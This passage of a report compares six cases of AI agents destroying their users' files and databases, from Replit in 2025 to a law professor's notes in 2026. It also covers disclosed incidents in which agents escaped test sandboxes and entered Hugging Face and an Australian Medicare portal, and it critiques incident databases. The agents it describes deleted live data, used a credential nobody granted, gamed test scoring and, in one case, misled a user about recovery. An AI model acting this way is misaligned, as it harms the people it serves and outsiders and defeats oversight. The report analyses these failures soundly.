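William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, Cross writes, his syllabus for the current term and a year of notes on constitutional law were gone. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox, which keeps online copies of files, including earlier versions. He published the story as a warning, according to *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* in Tom's Hardware.

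Baude's case is the least explained of the six. He has not said publicly which Claude model he used or which program gave it access to his files, and nobody has described the command that deleted them. The agent may have mistaken one folder for another, or it may have decided that the newer files were in the way. It blamed "carelessness" in its apology, which is consistent with either explanation.

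The case extends the comparison beyond programming. Baude gave an agent a clerical job and left the room, as more and more office workers do. He had no staging environment, hosting provider or access token. He recovered everything because an ordinary consumer service was already keeping older versions of his files.

### The six cases side by side

| Case | Task | Agent's access | Instruction against the act | Destroyed | Recovered from | Main witnesses |
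|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Build an application | Live database, through Replit's platform | Yes, a code freeze | Live database | Replit's rollback | Lemkin and Replit's chief executive |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Move a website and clean up duplicates | The site's AWS systems, through Terraform | None known | Live systems, database and snapshots | A snapshot held by AWS | Grigorev |
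| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine work in staging | A token it found in a file | A rule against guessing, and perhaps a broader one | Production volume, with its backups made unavailable | Railway's copies | Crane and Railway |
| Opus 5 and Supabase, July 2026 | Rework pages and repair the database's structure | Live database, granted by the developer | None known | All 22 tables | Backups and other sources, for most of it | The developer, on Reddit |
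| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Refresh a copy of a project | The developer's files | Reportedly, not to touch the original | 48,218 files and the Git history | No recovery reported | The developer, on Reddit |
| Baude, November 2026 | Renumber pages | His files | None known | A syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox's older versions | Baude |

### Agents that entered other people's systems

In all six cases, the agent damaged the data of the person or company it was working for. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed incidents in which agents got into other parties' systems.

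On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

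Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports three occasions on which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to carry out similar reviews.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents". In one case, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The prime minister called the direct effects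 minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The PocketOS agent used a valid token for PocketOS's own account and did not break into anything. Like the agents in the other group, though, it used access that nobody had given it for the task.

The two kinds of incident also became public differently. Crane knew within minutes that his database was gone and went public the next day, with little idea of what had happened inside the agent. OpenAI and Anthropic had the agents' complete records, but the organizations affected might never have noticed an intruder. The public learns of deletions when victims are willing to report them, but learns of intrusions when AI companies search their own records and decide to publish, and in the Medicare case the victim waited about three months for that. Because disclosure depends on different parties, disclosure counts can't be used to compare how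 often the two occur.

### How two incident databases record PocketOS

Two public collections have entries on the PocketOS deletion, and both took it from the press.

Daniel Atherton edits the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, which accepts submissions from anyone. The entry lists three reports, from Tom's Hardware, PC Gamer and Cybersecurity News, which all retell Crane's story. The stored Tom's Hardware report dates from before the recovery and describes the database's destruction as "irretrievable", but the entry's own summary mentions that Railway helped recover the data.

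Software classified the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness", the intent as "unintentional" and the main cause as "AI". The "AI" label records what the reports presented as the main cause, not the result of an investigation. The entry names Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as developers, and PocketOS as both the deployer and a victim. It lists Railway as neither a developer nor a deployer, but includes Railway's API among the "implicated AI systems", although the API is not an AI system.

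The page also has a list of suggested similar incidents, which software picks by comparing the wording. The list for PocketOS includes a video game with an unbalanced AI, a security robot that drove into a fountain, and the 2016 theft from the DAO, a cryptocurrency investment fund. The list for the Opus 5 case includes two accidents with self-driving or driver-assisted cars and a copyright dispute. Neither list includes the Replit deletion, which is Incident 1152 in the same database. Readers can flag such mistakes on the site.

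The second collection, the OECD's monitor, gathers and classifies news reports automatically. Its summary gives the wrong length for the outage and says that the agent deleted the database "after misinterpreting a routine task", but by Crane's account the agent understood the task and went beyond it. The summary also reports "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. The monitor classifies the case under real estate as well as IT infrastructure, perhaps because PocketOS's business is rentals. The OECD warns against reporting the text as its official view.

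Despite these errors, the entries are good for finding the original reports. The errors matter more to a researcher who counts entries by cause, industry or harm, because the counts will include the wrong labels.

### Why the collections can't give a rate

An accurate collection would still not show how often agents delete things they shouldn't. The number of cases that reach the public depends on three quantities:

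public cases = sessions × chance of a serious deletion per session × chance that a deletion becomes public

Only the number of public deletions is known, and only roughly. Suppose people ran 100 million agent sessions in some period and six serious deletions became public. If one deletion in ten becomes public, there were 60, or about one in every 1.7 million sessions. If only one in 10,000 does, there were 60,000, or about one in every 1,700 sessions. The figures for sessions and reporting are invented, but the six public cases fit both rates equally well, and a company would plan very differently for each.

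Most deletions probably never become public, since these cases are known only because the developers and companies involved chose to describe them. A company that loses customers' data has good reasons to keep quiet, and one that restores a backup within minutes has little to report. Some people describe their losses only where few outsiders will read about them, such as Railway's support forum, which has several examples, including the production volume that a customer deleted on 13 April. In many of these examples nobody says whether an agent was involved, and without that detail a deletion can't be included in a database of AI incidents.

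The deletions that become public are not typical. Crane's post had millions of readers, a dramatic confession and several parties to blame. Lemkin was already well known among software founders. Editors who have seen one such story do well will also look for the next. Tom's Hardware alone has covered at least six deletions by agents since July 2025. A monitor that collects incidents from the news will tend to reflect the press's interest as much as the agents' behavior.

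This makes comparisons between companies unreliable too. Five of the six cases in the table involved Claude models. Claude could be more prone to deleting data than its competitors, but programmers may also use it more for this kind of work, or its confessions may have drawn more press coverage. In the controlled tests by Qu and colleagues, agents running other companies' models also overstepped.

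More entries in the AI Incident Database also don't mean that agents are getting worse. The Replit case is number 1152, PocketOS is 1469 and the Opus 5 case is 1676. If cases are numbered in the order they are added, the database grew by 317 in the roughly nine months between the first two deletions and by 207 in the next three, about twice the rate. But those numbers cover AI incidents of every kind, and the database can grow faster because more people use AI, more people submit reports or its editors work through a backlog. The database also lists some similar cases as "variants" of existing incidents, without their own numbers, so the count can be lower than the number of events recorded.

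The most useful missing figure is the number of uneventful sessions. The developer in the Opus 5 case complained that he had built his site with weaker models that "never wiped my database". He was also describing many sessions that no incident database will record. Anthropic and Cursor could count sessions and search their records for deletions that users then tried to reverse, but neither seems to have published such a figure.

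### Which patterns hold across the cases

The most consistent pattern is that the agent destroyed something valuable, apparently believing it was disposable. The supposed target was a set of duplicates at DataTalks.Club, a scratch database in the Supabase case and an old copy in the September case. Another agent took a home directory for a temporary backup. The only evidence that the PocketOS agent took the volume for a staging one is its written confession. In each case the disposable thing and the valuable one were connected in a way that was easy to miss, through an outdated list, a web address, a folder that pointed elsewhere or possibly a shared identifier.

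Written rules and approval prompts have limited value here, because the agent and the person approving its command may share a mistaken belief. A separate login that can't reach the live system would stop the command even if both were mistaken.

In three cases, backups stored near the data were lost along with it. Railway's volume backups became unavailable, Terraform deleted the automated snapshots at DataTalks.Club, and the script in September damaged the Git history inside the project folder. Grigorev and Crane both depended on copies that their providers kept but customers could not see, and neither could have been sure beforehand that those copies existed.

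Kaya and colleagues concluded from Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS that the instructions given to the agent did not stop it, and that a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. The second conclusion has held up fairly well in later cases. Dropbox saved Baude's notes, and backups saved most of the Supabase site. The developer who lost 48,000 files had no such layer and apparently got nothing back. Replit is a less clear example, because the same company ran both the agent and the rollback, so the rollback may not have been beyond the agent's reach.

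The first conclusion has weaker support. Only Lemkin is known to have plainly forbidden the kind of action his agent took. The intent of Crane's published rules covered the deletion more clearly than their wording did, and the only source for the instruction in the September case is weak. No account of the DataTalks.Club deletion mentions a prohibition, and in that case the agent warned its user.

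Only the PocketOS agent went looking for a credential. Anthropic's staff had seen Opus 4.6 do the same. In the other five losses, the agents used access that their users or platforms had given them, so better control of tokens would not have saved that data.

Only the Replit agent is known to have misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. The agents in the Supabase and September cases reported the damage before the developers noticed it, though the September agent did so only after the script had finished.
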